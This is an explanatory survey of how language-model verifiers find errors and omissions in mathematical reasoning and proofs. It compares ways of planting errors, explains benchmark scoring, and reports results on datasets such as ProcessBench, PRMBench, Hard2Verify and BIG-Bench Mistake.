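The model could list words to remove and words to add. It caught a wrong addition if it listed that word for removal, and a deletion if it listed the missing word to be added back. The researchers used the original keys to measure how often it suggested unnecessary changes.

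| Reviewer | Wrong additions caught | Deletions caught | Words added per original key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.46 |

The largest of these open models restored many more of the deleted words, but it also added an average of more than five words to keys that needed none. A few of these additions may have been right, because WordNet lacks some synonyms, but much of the improvement probably came from proposing more words.

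To avoid vague word meanings, Chen and colleagues repeated the test with lists of 15 words and mechanical rules such as "contains a double letter". The reviewer saw the full list, so it could find a missing entry by checking each word. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 caught 94.3% of the wrong additions and 63.6% of the deletions, a seemingly much smaller gap, but it also proposed removals from 64.0% of the correct keys and additions to 54.4%. Subtracting these false-alarm rates leaves 30.3 percentage points for wrong additions and 9.2 for deletions. The 95% interval for deletions runs from −1.3 to 19.7, so the model may have had no real ability to detect them.

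Missing entries are harder to catch than wrong ones partly because the reviewer has limited information. Suppose the reviewer can test perfectly whether a given word belongs in the key, but can test only some of the possible words. One test exposes a wrong entry, which is already on the page, but to find a missing entry the reviewer must first think of the word. Two correct keys could agree on every word the reviewer tests and differ on one it never thinks of, so the tests cannot certify that nothing is missing. The reviewer might still find the missing word by luck or good judgement.

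Let S be the current key and S* the correct one. The share of entries that are valid is |S ∩ S*| / |S|, and the share of valid answers that the key contains is |S ∩ S*| / |S*|. If reviewers only delete wrong entries, each round of deletions raises the first share but leaves the second unchanged.

In mathematics, a reader can often check whether a list of solutions is complete, as well as whether each one is correct. A cubic equation has at most three real solutions, so a reader who has found −2, 0 and 2 for x³ = 4x knows that there are no others. Finding only two does not prove that a third exists, but it is a good reason to look for one. There is no comparable limit on how many synonyms a word can have, which is one reason not to apply these percentages to proofs.

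Extended reasoning may also help where a clear rule exists. When GPT-5.1 compiled the word lists itself, turning on reasoning raised its F1 score from 67.3% to 97.6%. Chen and colleagues think reasoning let it apply the rule to one word at a time. GPT-5.1 was writing lists rather than reviewing them, but a reviewer could work the same way.

### Skipped steps that verifiers accept

Petrov and colleagues compared the style of correct mathematical proofs, so they first had to discard the incorrect ones. They used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to check each solution's final answer and then whether every step followed from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. To test this verifier, they compared its verdicts on 200 solutions with those of the stronger GPT-5.4 and inspected the 17 disagreements by hand.

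The verifier was wrong in 13 of the 17. In 10 of these, it accepted a solution that omitted an important step. In the other three, it was too strict. Two of those solutions reused an earlier argument without spelling out the analogy, and the third involved a garbled problem statement. Most of the 10 incomplete solutions used a method that could plausibly have led to a full proof, which may be why the verifier accepted them.

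These omissions were natural errors, and there were only 10. The check also did not measure how many omissions the verifier caught. Petrov and colleagues inspected only the disagreements, so a gap that both models accepted would not be counted. Since the two models may well miss the same gaps, 10 is best read as a minimum for the sample. Still, the verifier was instructed to check for completeness, and most of its known errors were failures to do so.

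A model grader can fail to notice an omission, or notice it and fail to penalise it. *QEDBENCH* (2026) compares model graders with human experts on university-level proofs. One problem asked for a definition of the dual of a plane graph, which has a vertex for each region of the drawing and an edge crossing each original edge. The expected answer included the assumption that the graph is connected. Some standard facts fail without this assumption. For example, taking the dual twice does not give back a disconnected graph, because a dual is always connected. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an answer without the assumption 0.9 out of 1 and praised its structure, while GPT-5.2 Pro identified the flaw. In other cases a grader noticed a fatal error and still awarded generous partial credit. *QEDBENCH* describes such graders as reading a proof as a "bag of valid mathematical statements", and an incomplete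 proof can easily consist entirely of valid statements.

### Listing what should be there

Models also have trouble noticing omissions outside long arguments and hard mathematics. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), they had to say what was missing from an edited text. They did poorly even with the original beside it, and worse when fewer passages were missing. Placeholders at the points of deletion helped substantially. This suggests renumbering the steps after deleting one from a proof, since a jump from step 3 to step 5 would probably act as a placeholder and make the test too easy.

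A real reader gets no placeholder but can list what the text should contain. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on clinical notes that models had checked against transcripts of consultations. They made pairs of notes, one intact and one with a single planted error, and counted how often a model scored the flawed note lower. Chance would give 0.5. Across eight ways of instructing the model, the results were 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Rewording the instructions or taking several votes changed how often the models objected but did not make them detect omissions well enough to be useful.

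Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The best single-prompt version caught 36.9% of the flawed notes, with false alarms on 6.2% of the intact ones. A version that checked each fact separately caught 24.6%, with 2.7% false alarms. Both versions missed most omissions, but a model can check for a specific fact by reading the note, which it can't do when asked only whether anything is missing.

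The same method is easy to apply to the proof about n² + n. The reader writes down "even" and "odd" before starting, then looks for an argument for each case. For x³ = 4x, the reader notes at the division that x must not be zero, then looks for where the solver deals with zero. Making the list is the hard part, because the reader of a proof has to derive the necessary cases and conditions from the mathematics, whereas a transcript contains every fact that Fox and colleagues wanted in the note.

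People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a separate experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, but Park and colleagues found that omissions were the hardest type for both people and models. Physicians know from training what a clinical note should contain, and an experienced mathematician may have a similar advantage with a familiar kind of proof.

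## How a corrupted step is written and checked

To plant an error, a researcher must decide how to change the chosen step and what to do with the steps after it. The researcher can make the change with a fixed rule, with a language model or by hand, and can also work in a formal language, where software confirms that the altered proof fails. These methods differ mostly in cost and in how certain the researcher can be that the altered step is wrong.

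### Fixed rules

The easiest method is to have a program change a number or an operator in a step. Golovneva and colleagues corrupted calculations this way. The program can corrupt thousands of chains in seconds and records exactly which character it changed. In step 3 of the running example, (x − 3)(x + 1) = 0, it might change the 1 to a 2, which gives the incorrect equation (x − 3)(x + 2) = 0.

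A rule can also leave the step correct. If a program changes the equals sign in step 2 to ≤, the step becomes x² − 2x − 3 ≤ 0, which still follows from step 1 because a quantity that equals 0 is also at most 0. Similarly, if a proof has shown that n < 5, then n < 6 is also true. A program that labels every changed step as wrong will mislabel these steps, and readers who rightly accept them will lose marks.

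Rules are also limited in the errors they can produce. A rule can easily flip a sign, but a plausible misuse of a theorem is harder to produce by rule because it has to fit the surrounding argument. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026) used a language model even for edits of one to three characters in *FormalRewardBench*. They argue that distinguishing an edit that changes a proof's meaning from one that only breaks its syntax requires some understanding of the proof.

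### A language model rewrites the step

A language model can insert nearly any kind of error with a short prompt, as GPT-4o did for *PRMBENCH*, but it is hard to confirm that the output contains the requested error. The prompt in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* makes a partial check possible by requiring the final answer to change. A program can compare the two answers, and if the original was right, a different answer shows that the new chain contains an error. The error may still be in a different step from the one intended, and there may be more than one.

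Requiring the answer to change also excludes some errors. If the model corrupts step 3 to (x − 3)(x − 1) = 0, the candidates are 3 and 1, the check in step 5 rejects 1, and the answer is still x = 3. The corrupted step contains an algebra error but does not meet the requirement.

In SPC, Chen and colleagues trained a model specially to write errors. They took pairs of steps from PRM800K, one correct and one incorrect, that continued the same partial solution. For each pair, GPT-4 picked one of five error types and described how to turn the correct step into the incorrect one. A small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, learned to imitate these descriptions. New items then went through an automatic test:

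1. Choose a random step from a correct solution written by a language model.
2. Have the trained model rewrite it.
3. Have the model that wrote the solution finish the problem several times from the original step and several times from the rewritten one.
4. Keep the pair only if at least 75% of the attempts from the original step succeed and none of the attempts from the rewritten step do.

This test needs no human labels, but most rewrites fail it. The first version of the error-writing model derailed the solver with 21.5% of its rewrites, and the final version with 33.6%. It improved by playing against a critic, a second model that learned to judge steps, and won a round if its step both derailed the solver and got past the critic. When training no longer penalised rewrites that failed to derail the solver, the derailment rate fell to 12.1%, probably because a model that learns only to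 be subtle drifts towards harmless edits.

Learning from these games raised the critic's average score on ProcessBench, a set of model-written solutions with human labels, from 70.8% to 77.7%. But the opponent had to be reasonably well matched. Adding errors from a game in which the critic won almost 87% of the rounds lowered its score from 76.8% to 72.0%.

The test's weakness is that it measures a step's consequences rather than its correctness. It rejects a false step if the solver recovers from it even once. It can also accept a true step that leads the solver into an unproductive approach. If the solver has probability p of succeeding after a step, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 0.25 and N = 8, that is about 10%, so the test will sometimes accept a true but unhelpful step by chance.

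### Experts work backwards from a marking scheme

A marking scheme assigns points to each part of a proof. Someone who knows the scheme can choose a grade first, then damage the parts whose lost points would bring the proof down to that grade. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) built the Trojan-Bench dataset this way in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* They started from the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), with a correct solution and a seven-point scheme for each.

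The first problem concerns the digits of nᵏ in base 2n. The last of its seven points requires choosing a large enough bound and proving that nᵏ has at most k digits. An expert who wants a solution to lose exactly one point can therefore leave out that short proof. Damaging a fundamental part loses more points, because later parts depend on it.

The result was 48 solutions made by experts, with these planted errors:

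| Type | Number | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Logical gap | 27 | A broad category that includes many unjustified claims |
| Misapplied theorem | 18 | The theorem's conditions do not hold, or it is the wrong theorem |
| Conceptual error | 12 | A wrong construction or a misreading of the problem |
| Computational slip | 8 | A minor miscalculation |
| Incomplete justification | 6 | Correct as far as it goes, but without some conditions or steps |
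| None | 6 | No planted error |

If each "none" marks one undamaged solution, the other 42 solutions contain 71 errors, about 1.7 each. Trojan-Bench is therefore better for testing grading than for testing the ability to find a single wrong step. Ospanov and colleagues used logical gaps most often because these are easy to control and spot, so the mix of error types does not reflect how often solvers make each mistake.

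Two experts graded all 48 solutions independently and then settled their disagreements. Before that discussion they had given the same grade to 58% of the solutions and grades within one point of each other to 85%. Ospanov and colleagues summarise agreement with *quadratic weighted kappa*:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²/49.

Oᵢⱼ is the number of solutions that received grade i from one grader and j from the other. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if each grader kept the same overall mix of grades but assigned them at random. The weights make a seven-point disagreement count 49 times as much as a one-point one. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

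The experts reached an agreement score of 0.76. Models given both the correct solution and the marking scheme all scored below 0.70, a guideline threshold for automated scoring in education. Without either, no model exceeded 0.53. The comparison slightly favors the models because they were scored against the grade the experts settled on, which should be more stable than one expert's first opinion. The test used 48 solutions to six problems, so small differences between models mean little.

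Most of the models were too lenient. Gemini 3 Pro gave about 1.4 points too many on average, and taking the most common of 16 grades did not help, because the attempts mostly agreed. Ospanov and colleagues raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from 0.45 to 0.63 by having the model write a defence of each grade from 0 to 7 and then judge the defences.

Three of the weaker models agreed with the experts more closely without the marking scheme. One solution to the sixth problem defined its graph wrongly at the start, and the experts gave it 0. GPT-5 Mini gave it an average of 0.75 without the scheme and 5.62 with it. The model identified that the later argument relied on the faulty graph but still gave partial credit for using the right theorem.

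This may partly be a side effect of the method. A proof made by damaging a correct solution keeps that solution's outline and theorems, which a confused solver's proof may lack, so it matches the headings of the marking scheme unusually well. With extended reasoning off, Qwen3.5 27B reached a kappa of 0.36 on the planted USAMO solutions and 0.80 on ProofBench, a collection of model-written proofs with natural errors. It had the correct solution and the marking scheme in both tests. The tests also differ in their problems and spread of grades, which both affect kappa, so planting the errors is only one possible cause of the gap.

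### Automating the marking-scheme method

Expert labour makes this method expensive, so Ospanov and colleagues also built an automated version, TROJAN. Claude Opus 4.6 received a problem, its correct solution, the marking scheme, one example written by a person and the number of points to award for each part. For a part with full marks, the model could copy or paraphrase the correct solution. For any other part, it had to introduce an error serious enough to match the points lost. Leaving an edge case unchecked might lose one point of three, while applying a theorem whose conditions do not hold might lose all three.

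The same model then criticised its work under a separate prompt, comparing each part with the intended score, and revised the proof. The process stopped when the critic accepted the proof twice in a row, or after five rounds. In a small trial with ten proofs per setting, experts' agreement with the intended grades was 0.58 after a single round and 0.88 under the chosen setting. With up to nine rounds, agreement ranged from 0.57 to 0.74.

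The pipeline produced 200 solutions to problems from four competitions, and two experts audited 50 of them. The intended grade matched the expert grade exactly in 67% of cases and came within one point in 83%. The remaining 17% are probably labeling errors rather than differences in judgment, because the two experts never differed from each other by more than one point. This error rate may be tolerable for comparing graders on average, but it is high for deciding whether a reader missed a particular error.

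The automated solutions were also somewhat easier to grade, with model agreement 0.07 higher than on the expert-made set. Training on them still improved Qwen3.5 9B from 0.70 to 0.79 on ProofBench's natural errors when the model had the correct solution and the scheme.

### Edits to formal proofs

Formal proofs leave much less doubt about whether an edit broke the proof. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a proof is code, and the software either accepts it or reports where it fails. If Lean accepts the edited proof, the edit left it valid, and the researcher discards the item.

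Ulusan and colleagues used Lean to build FormalRewardBench, a test for models that score proofs. It contains 250 pairs of proofs for competition-level problems, and each pair has one correct and one incorrect proof. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the incorrect proofs in five ways, 50 for each. The last three columns give the share of pairs in which a model picked the correct proof. The model saw each pair in both orders and had to be right both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

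| Method | What Claude Opus 4.5 did | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Selene 1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal change | Changed one detail of a correct proof | 46% | 26% | 44% |
| Misleading comments | Added comments defending another model's failed proof | 52% | 40% | 44% |
| Python code | Wrote a program instead of a proof | 72% | 38% | 96% |
| Forced mistake | Wrote a new proof with a typical error | 50% | 46% | 18% |
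| Long proof | Wrote an elaborate proof that failed | 60% | 36% | 20% |

Only the minimal changes are strictly planted errors, because only they start from a correct proof and change it in one known place. In one example, the theorem is that a < b and b < c imply a < c. The correct proof cites the two assumptions in that order, and the corrupted proof cites them in reverse. The misleading comments accompany natural errors by other models. The long proofs are also close to natural errors, since the printed prompt specifies only length and complexity, and only the proofs that fail in Lean are kept.

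For each theorem and method, the model wrote three candidates. Each candidate, except the Python programs, had to parse as Lean code but fail Lean's check. A further filter removed candidates that failed for obvious reasons, such as a stray symbol. Ulusan and colleagues also inspected 50 pairs by hand.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the best overall score, 59.8%, even though it also wrote the errors. Its five scores in the table average 56%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Selene, a model trained to judge other models' answers, recognised almost every Python program but did worse than chance on the forced mistakes and long proofs. Models trained to write Lean proofs did worst, with a top score of 24.4%. One of them, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B, was right 94.9% of the time when the correct proof came first and 9.8% when it came second, so it mostly chose the first proof. With 50 pairs per method,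 a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so the ranking of the methods for any one model is rough. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

A failed check does not prove that the mathematics is wrong, because Lean can also reject a proof for using an unsuitable command. In one example from Ulusan and colleagues, the proof establishes that n + 0 = 0 + n and that 0 + n = n. Together these imply the claim that n + 0 = n, but according to the paper, the proof fails because its last command cannot combine them. A mathematician would hardly call this an error of reasoning. Lean can also report a failure later in the proof than the edit, for instance when an altered intermediate claim is provable but too weak for the next step.

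### Frozen, edited and regenerated continuations

Once the chosen step is wrong, the steps after it need to be reviewed. Suppose step 2 of the running example becomes x² − 2x + 3 = 0.

In a *frozen continuation*, all later steps stay as they were. Step 3 still reads (x − 3)(x + 1) = 0, and the chain ends with x = 3. The mismatch between steps 2 and 3 reveals the error. Labels for the later steps also become doubtful, because step 3 follows from step 1 but not from step 2. Steps 1 and 2 together imply any statement, since substituting x² = 2x + 3 from step 1 into the corrupted step 2 gives the contradiction 6 = 0.

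Leaving the steps after an error unchanged can show whether a reader notices a local change when everything else is intact. This works best when no later step depends on the altered one. It cannot show whether the error would have changed the answer, because the original answer is kept regardless. The minimal changes in FormalRewardBench also leave the later steps as they were. A contradiction between the altered step and later ones matters less there, because the reader has to choose between two whole proofs rather than locate a step.

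In an *edited continuation*, somebody rewrites the later steps to agree with the error:

3. The discriminant is (−2)² − 4·1·3 = −8.
4. This is negative, so no real x satisfies the equation.
5. There are no candidates to check.
6. The original equation has no real solution.

Every step after step 2 now depends on the error, directly or indirectly, and nothing in the chain contradicts it, so a reader has to compare step 2 with step 1 to locate it. This makes edited continuations the fairest test of finding the first wrong step. However, a reader who can solve the problem knows that x = 3 works, and can tell from the conclusion that there is an error, though not where it is.

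Li and colleagues edited later steps in EIC-Math, and the TROJAN prompt likewise requires one coherent attempt by a single imagined student. Editing later steps takes more work and creates more chances for accidental errors. If the editor miscalculates the discriminant as +8, the chain gains a second, unrecorded error. Edited continuations also can't be used to measure how often errors affect answers, because the editor decided the error's effect.

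In a *regenerated continuation*, a model receives the problem, step 1 and the corrupted step 2, and writes the remaining steps. It may continue from the corrupted equation and conclude that there is no solution. It may point out the wrong sign and correct it. It may also write (x − 3)(x + 1) = 0 without comment and get x = 3, which is a silent recovery.

This design measures how an error affects later reasoning. It requires repeated runs, because the same model can respond differently each time, and comparison runs from the original step, because a model may fail the problem even without the inserted error. Chen and colleagues included both in their test of rewritten steps, but they kept only errors from which the solver never recovered, so their selected items cannot be used to estimate how often the solver recovers.

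A researcher can also give readers regenerated chains. The label for the first wrong step remains valid because the model only adds steps after it. Chains that contain a remark such as "wait, the sign in step 2 is wrong" must be removed because they show the reader where the error is.

### Checks before an item enters a test

**The step is really wrong.** In algebra, substituting one number may be enough to show this. Setting x = 3 satisfies step 1, since both sides equal 9, but makes the left side of the corrupted step 2 equal 6 instead of 0. The harmless edit from the fixed rule, x² − 2x − 3 ≤ 0, would pass the same check because every solution of step 1 satisfies it. Substitution cannot detect a bad argument for a true conclusion. A person has to read the argument, or a researcher has to write it formally and check whether Lean rejects it for the intended reason.

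The corrupted step must be the first wrong step in the chain. A correct final answer does not guarantee that every earlier step is correct. If the source chain already contains an earlier error, a reader who correctly identifies it will be marked wrong because the answer key lists the inserted error. When the corruption is a deleted step, there is no line to label, so the label goes on the next step that needs the missing one, and its number must account for the deletion.

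**Nothing else should have changed in meaning.** If the continuation is frozen, a program can compare the old and new chains and confirm that they differ only in the chosen step. An edited continuation needs a closer reading to check that each later step follows, assuming the planted error is true, and that the problem itself is unchanged. Language models tend to tidy up notation as they rewrite, which can change the meaning of a condition.

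**The edit should not be visible.** The altered step should match its neighbours in length, notation and tone. TROJAN's prompt forbids a patchwork of correct and incorrect passages, but it also lets the model copy the parts that earn full marks from the correct solution. A grader who has that solution could find many of the errors by looking for where the wording differs, without following the proof.

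The model that writes the corrupted step can also rewrite some correct steps without changing their meaning, so that a change in style no longer signals an error. To test this, a researcher can train a simple program to guess the corrupted step from length, punctuation and word choice alone. If the program beats chance, readers may also be able to identify the step by its style.

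## Datasets for finding the first wrong step

In these datasets, the reader receives a problem and a solution with numbered steps, and returns the number of the first wrong step or says that there is none. If step 2 of the running example reads x² − 2x + 3 = 0 and the later steps follow from it, the right answer is 2. For the original chain, it is "none". Researchers usually accept only an exact match, so a reader that answers 3 gets no credit, even if it noticed that something was wrong with the equation.

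### Why labels often stop at the first error

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) told annotators to skip the rest of a chain once they had marked a step wrong. This saves work and avoids having to decide how to label later steps that inherit the error.

Labelling only the first wrong step can miss a more serious error later in the proof. *AdvancedMathBench* reports that model-written proofs often contain a small slip well before the error that invalidates them. Suppose a proof has a notation slip in step 2 and relies on a false lemma in step 6. If the label is 2, a reader can get full credit without reaching the lemma. The experts who labelled proofs for this benchmark therefore read to the end. They recorded the first *fatal error*, which invalidates the whole argument, and all the *recoverable errors*, which a small correction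 would fix.

### The ProcessBench score

ProcessBench (2024) is a set of 3,400 model-written solutions, and its scoring formula has spread to other datasets. Let a be the share of flawed solutions in which the reader names the right step, and b the share of correct solutions in which the reader says there is no error. The score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2ab/(a + b).

A verifier with a = 0.60 and b = 0.90 scores 1.08/1.50 = 0.72. A verifier that never flags an error has a = 0 and b = 1, so it scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.50. Pandit and colleagues call this measure *balanced F1*, because "F1" normally combines precision and recall.

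On Hard2Verify, Llama 3.3 70B behaved almost like a verifier that flags nothing. Its ordinary average was 49.4% and its balanced F1 was 2.5%, which together imply that it passed about 98% of the correct solutions and located about 1% of the errors.

Pandit and colleagues compare verifiers with a random guesser that scores 50%, which is a sensible baseline for a yes-or-no question but much too high for locating an error. Their solutions average 9.3 steps, so a guesser that guesses "no error" half the time and otherwise picks a step at random would be right on about 5% of the flawed solutions and 50% of the correct ones, for a balanced F1 of roughly 10%. Srivatsa and colleagues computed a random baseline for solutions that all contained an error, and got 18.3% on short grade-school solutions and 9.5% on the longer ones from PRM800K.

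### BIG-Bench Mistake

Tyen and colleagues released BIG-Bench Mistake in 2023. It contains 2,186 reasoning chains that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five tasks: sorting words, tracking objects as people swap them, solving small logic puzzles, doing multi-step arithmetic and closing brackets in the right order. The errors occurred naturally. The tasks are easy for people to check. For four of them, at least three annotators without special expertise read each chain, and they agreed almost perfectly, with Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement) between 0.979 and 0.998. A program did most of the labelling for the bracket task.

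Checking final answers would have been a poor substitute for these labels. Annotators found a mistake in 294 of the 300 logic-puzzle chains, but 45 of the 300 reached the right answer, so at least 39 of those 45 contained a mistake.

GPT-4 did best of the five models that Tyen and colleagues tested, with 52.9% accuracy averaged over the tasks. Reasoning models have since done much better. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, reran the test in a study published in February 2026:

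| Model | Brackets | Logic puzzles | Arithmetic | Tracking objects | Sorting words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 17.1% | 40.7% | 44.0% | 62.3% | 35.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.7% | 66.9% | 90.3% | 94.6% | 53.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.5% | 78.3% | 90.7% | 92.0% | 50.7% |
| o3 | 88.7% | 82.7% | 91.0% | 92.0% | 64.3% |

OpenAI's o3 averages 83.7% over the five tasks. The comparison slightly disadvantages GPT-4, because its figures here match the setup in which Tyen and colleagues asked for the step number directly, while its 52.9% came from judging each step separately.

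Size alone does not explain the improvement, since QwQ-32B is a fairly small open model. Explicit reasoning seems to help most on tasks that need careful bookkeeping. Von Recum and colleagues tested two versions of the open model Qwen3-30B, one that reasons at length before answering and one that does not. The reasoning version scored 50.8% on word sorting, compared with 2.8% for the other, while both scored about 76% on arithmetic.

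### Asking for a number or judging every step

A verifier can name the first wrong step directly, or it can judge each step in turn and give the first one it rejects as its answer. When Tyen and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the steps one at a time on BIG-Bench Mistake, its average score rose from 39.8% to 52.9%. When it also wrote out its reasoning about every step, its score rose to 90.7% on tracking objects but fell to 10.3% on the logic puzzles.

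Across models, accuracy on chains without mistakes fell as the number of separate judgements grew. Tyen and colleagues suggest that this is because each judgement is another opportunity for a false alarm. If a verifier wrongly rejects each correct step independently with probability q, it passes a correct chain of n steps with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.05 and n = 8, that probability is about 66%.

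On Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues had models label all the steps in one response and took the first step labelled wrong as the first error. This raised GPT-5's balanced F1 from 69.7% to 75.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5% to 62.8%, but lowered that of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B from 45.2% to 33.6%. Stronger models mostly scored higher, probably because the format made them check every step. Pandit and colleagues recommend choosing the format separately for each verifier.

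### ProcessBench and the limits of older mathematical data

ProcessBench takes its problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level collections. People labelled the first wrong step in each solution. Pandit and colleagues count only about a tenth of the problems as open-ended, so for most of them, a verifier that can solve the problem can use the final answer as a clue to whether the solution contains an error.

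*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) reports scores for process reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The paper's best model averaged 73.6%, scoring 83.2% on the grade-school problems and 66.5% on Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four sources for it. Both parts of the score were lower on Omni-MATH than on the grade-school problems. The share of errors the model located fell from 73.4% to 57.6%, and the share of correct solutions it passed fell from 95.9% to 78.8%.

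Some process reward models do badly at finding the first wrong step because of their training data. One model in the same study was trained on Math-Shepherd, a dataset that scores a step by how often a model's continuations from it reach the right answer. False steps therefore got high scores when a model could recover from them. On Omni-MATH, the trained model accepted 96.7% of the correct solutions but located 4.0% of the errors, for an F1 of 7.6%.

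A model can score high on ProcessBench but much lower on harder proofs. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78.3% on ProcessBench and 37.3% on Hard2Verify.

### Hard2Verify and errors in research papers

The 200 solutions in Hard2Verify are attempts by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 at 80 problems from recent competitions. More than three quarters of the solutions are for open-ended problems. Experts marked 1,080 steps correct and 780 wrong, counting steps that inherit an earlier error as wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 got over half its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were fully correct.

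Weak verifiers failed on this set by approving nearly everything. Raising gpt-oss-120B's reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased its balanced F1 for judging every step from 61.5% to 74.6%. Taking a majority vote over many quick attempts by the smaller gpt-oss-20B hardly helped. Pandit and colleagues suggest that because checking a proof is sequential, a verifier gains more from spending longer on each step than from making several quick attempts.

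Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, on the same solutions. One method asked the model which steps were wrong. The other had it rewrite the proof as small modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then check each module separately. With up to eight runs combined, both methods found around 90% of the wrong steps. This figure is the share of all wrong steps found, including inherited ones, so it cannot be compared with GPT-5's first-error score of 75.7%. A step also counted as found if any run flagged it, so combining more runs catches more errors but adds false alarms.

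One error in the paper shows how small a natural error in a strong proof can be. A solution to a 2024 olympiad problem proved that a set S cannot contain both d and −d for nonzero d, and later cited this result to claim that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign. The claim does not follow, because the set {2, −3} satisfies the earlier result but has elements of opposite sign. The module check found the error because it put the earlier result next to the sentence that misused it.

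Barkallah and colleagues also collected 40 errors that authors later corrected in 35 mathematics papers. On these longer texts, the modular method found clearly more errors than the direct one. The labels include only errors the authors disclosed, so some apparent false alarms may be real errors that nobody has reported. The set is also small enough that a detection rate of 50% would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

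### Proofs from university mathematics

*AdvancedMathBench* includes a verifier set, VerifierBench, with 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. A verifier must judge whether each proof is valid and explain why. A grading model compares the explanation with experts' notes, and an invalid proof counts as caught only if the verifier found the right fault. The grading model agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time.

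DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best balanced F1, 65.1%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 64.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted 78.1% of the valid proofs and rejected 70.6% of the invalid ones, but the second figure falls to 55.8% if it must also give an adequate reason. About a fifth of its rejections of invalid proofs were therefore inadequately justified, and grading only the verdict would have credited them.

The verifiers also fail in different ways. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 93.8% of the valid proofs but caught only 35.0% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 was stricter, and when it wrongly rejected a proof, it had nearly always treated a conventional omission or harmless notation as a serious fault. The researchers deliberately made the set difficult by keeping proofs on which a verifier's repeated verdicts disagreed and discarding the easy ones.

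### Planted errors in PRMBench

PRMBench, which Song and colleagues released in January 2025, is the main large set of planted errors in mathematical solutions. GPT-4o altered correct solutions from PRM800K, using a separate prompt for each class of error. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the items and judged that over 92% of the modifications were correct and over 98% differed from the original. If the 92% rate holds for the whole dataset, up to about 500 of the 6,216 items have a faulty modification.

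There are nine classes. The table gives the average position of the first faulty step and the scores of Gemini 2.0 Thinking and of people.

| Class | What GPT-4o introduced | Position | Gemini | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | An unnecessary step | 7.8 | 68.5 | 80.2 |
| Circular logic | A return to an earlier step | 4.9 | 63.8 | 81.7 |
| Empirical soundness | A claim that contradicts known facts | 8.0 | 72.9 | 84.8 |
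| Step consistency | A step that contradicts another | 9.1 | 71.3 | 85.0 |
| Domain consistency | A rule that holds elsewhere but not here | 6.8 | 71.0 | 81.3 |
| Confidence | A false claim made with great confidence | 11.4 | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| Prerequisites | A missing condition or premise | 6.2 | 60.3 | 81.6 |
| Deception | A subtly altered statement | 8.3 | 65.7 | 82.1 |
| Multiple solutions | Nothing: these are correct alternative solutions | none | 99.8 | 96.2 |

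Overall, Gemini scored 68.8 and people scored 83.8. OpenAI's o1-mini also scored 68.8, on a sample of 394 items. Gemini did worst on missing prerequisites, which was also the class where it trailed people by the most. This agrees with the other evidence that models have trouble with omissions.

Two of the classes, redundancy and circular logic, fit poorly with the task of finding a wrong step. Under Song and colleagues' definition, a redundant step does not affect correctness, and they treat circular logic as a form of redundancy. The two classes make up about a quarter of the items. A verifier that accepts a harmless repetition loses marks on these items, even though it has made no mathematical mistake.

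PRMBench also uses a different score, because a verifier has to judge every step. Pisano and Navigli describe it as the ordinary average of two F1 scores, one for recognising correct steps and one for recognising faulty ones. An average solution has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 (about 16%) are faulty. A verifier that approves every step would therefore get an F1 of about 91 on correct steps and 0 on faulty ones, which average to about 46. Some of the models that Song and colleagues tested did little better. ReasonEval-7B scored 60 while recognising only 21% of the faulty steps.

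By April 2026, Pisano and Navigli had a 7-billion-parameter process reward model that scored 67.5 on PRMBench. They left out models trained on PRM800K because PRMBench reuses solutions from that dataset, so those models may have been trained on the originals.

### Comparing the datasets

The last column gives the approximate score of a verifier that approves everything, which shows how little the raw numbers can be compared.

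| Dataset | Errors | Size | Labels | A high score | Approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Mistake | Natural, by PaLM 2 | 2,186 chains | First wrong step, by people or a program | o3: 84% | 11% |
| ProcessBench | Natural, by various models | 3,400 solutions | First wrong step, by people | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B: 78% | 0% |
| Hard2Verify | Natural, by three leading models of 2025 | 200 solutions | Every step, by experts | GPT-5: 76% | 0% |
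| VerifierBench | Natural, by various models | 888 proofs | Fatal and recoverable errors, by experts | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 65% | 0% |
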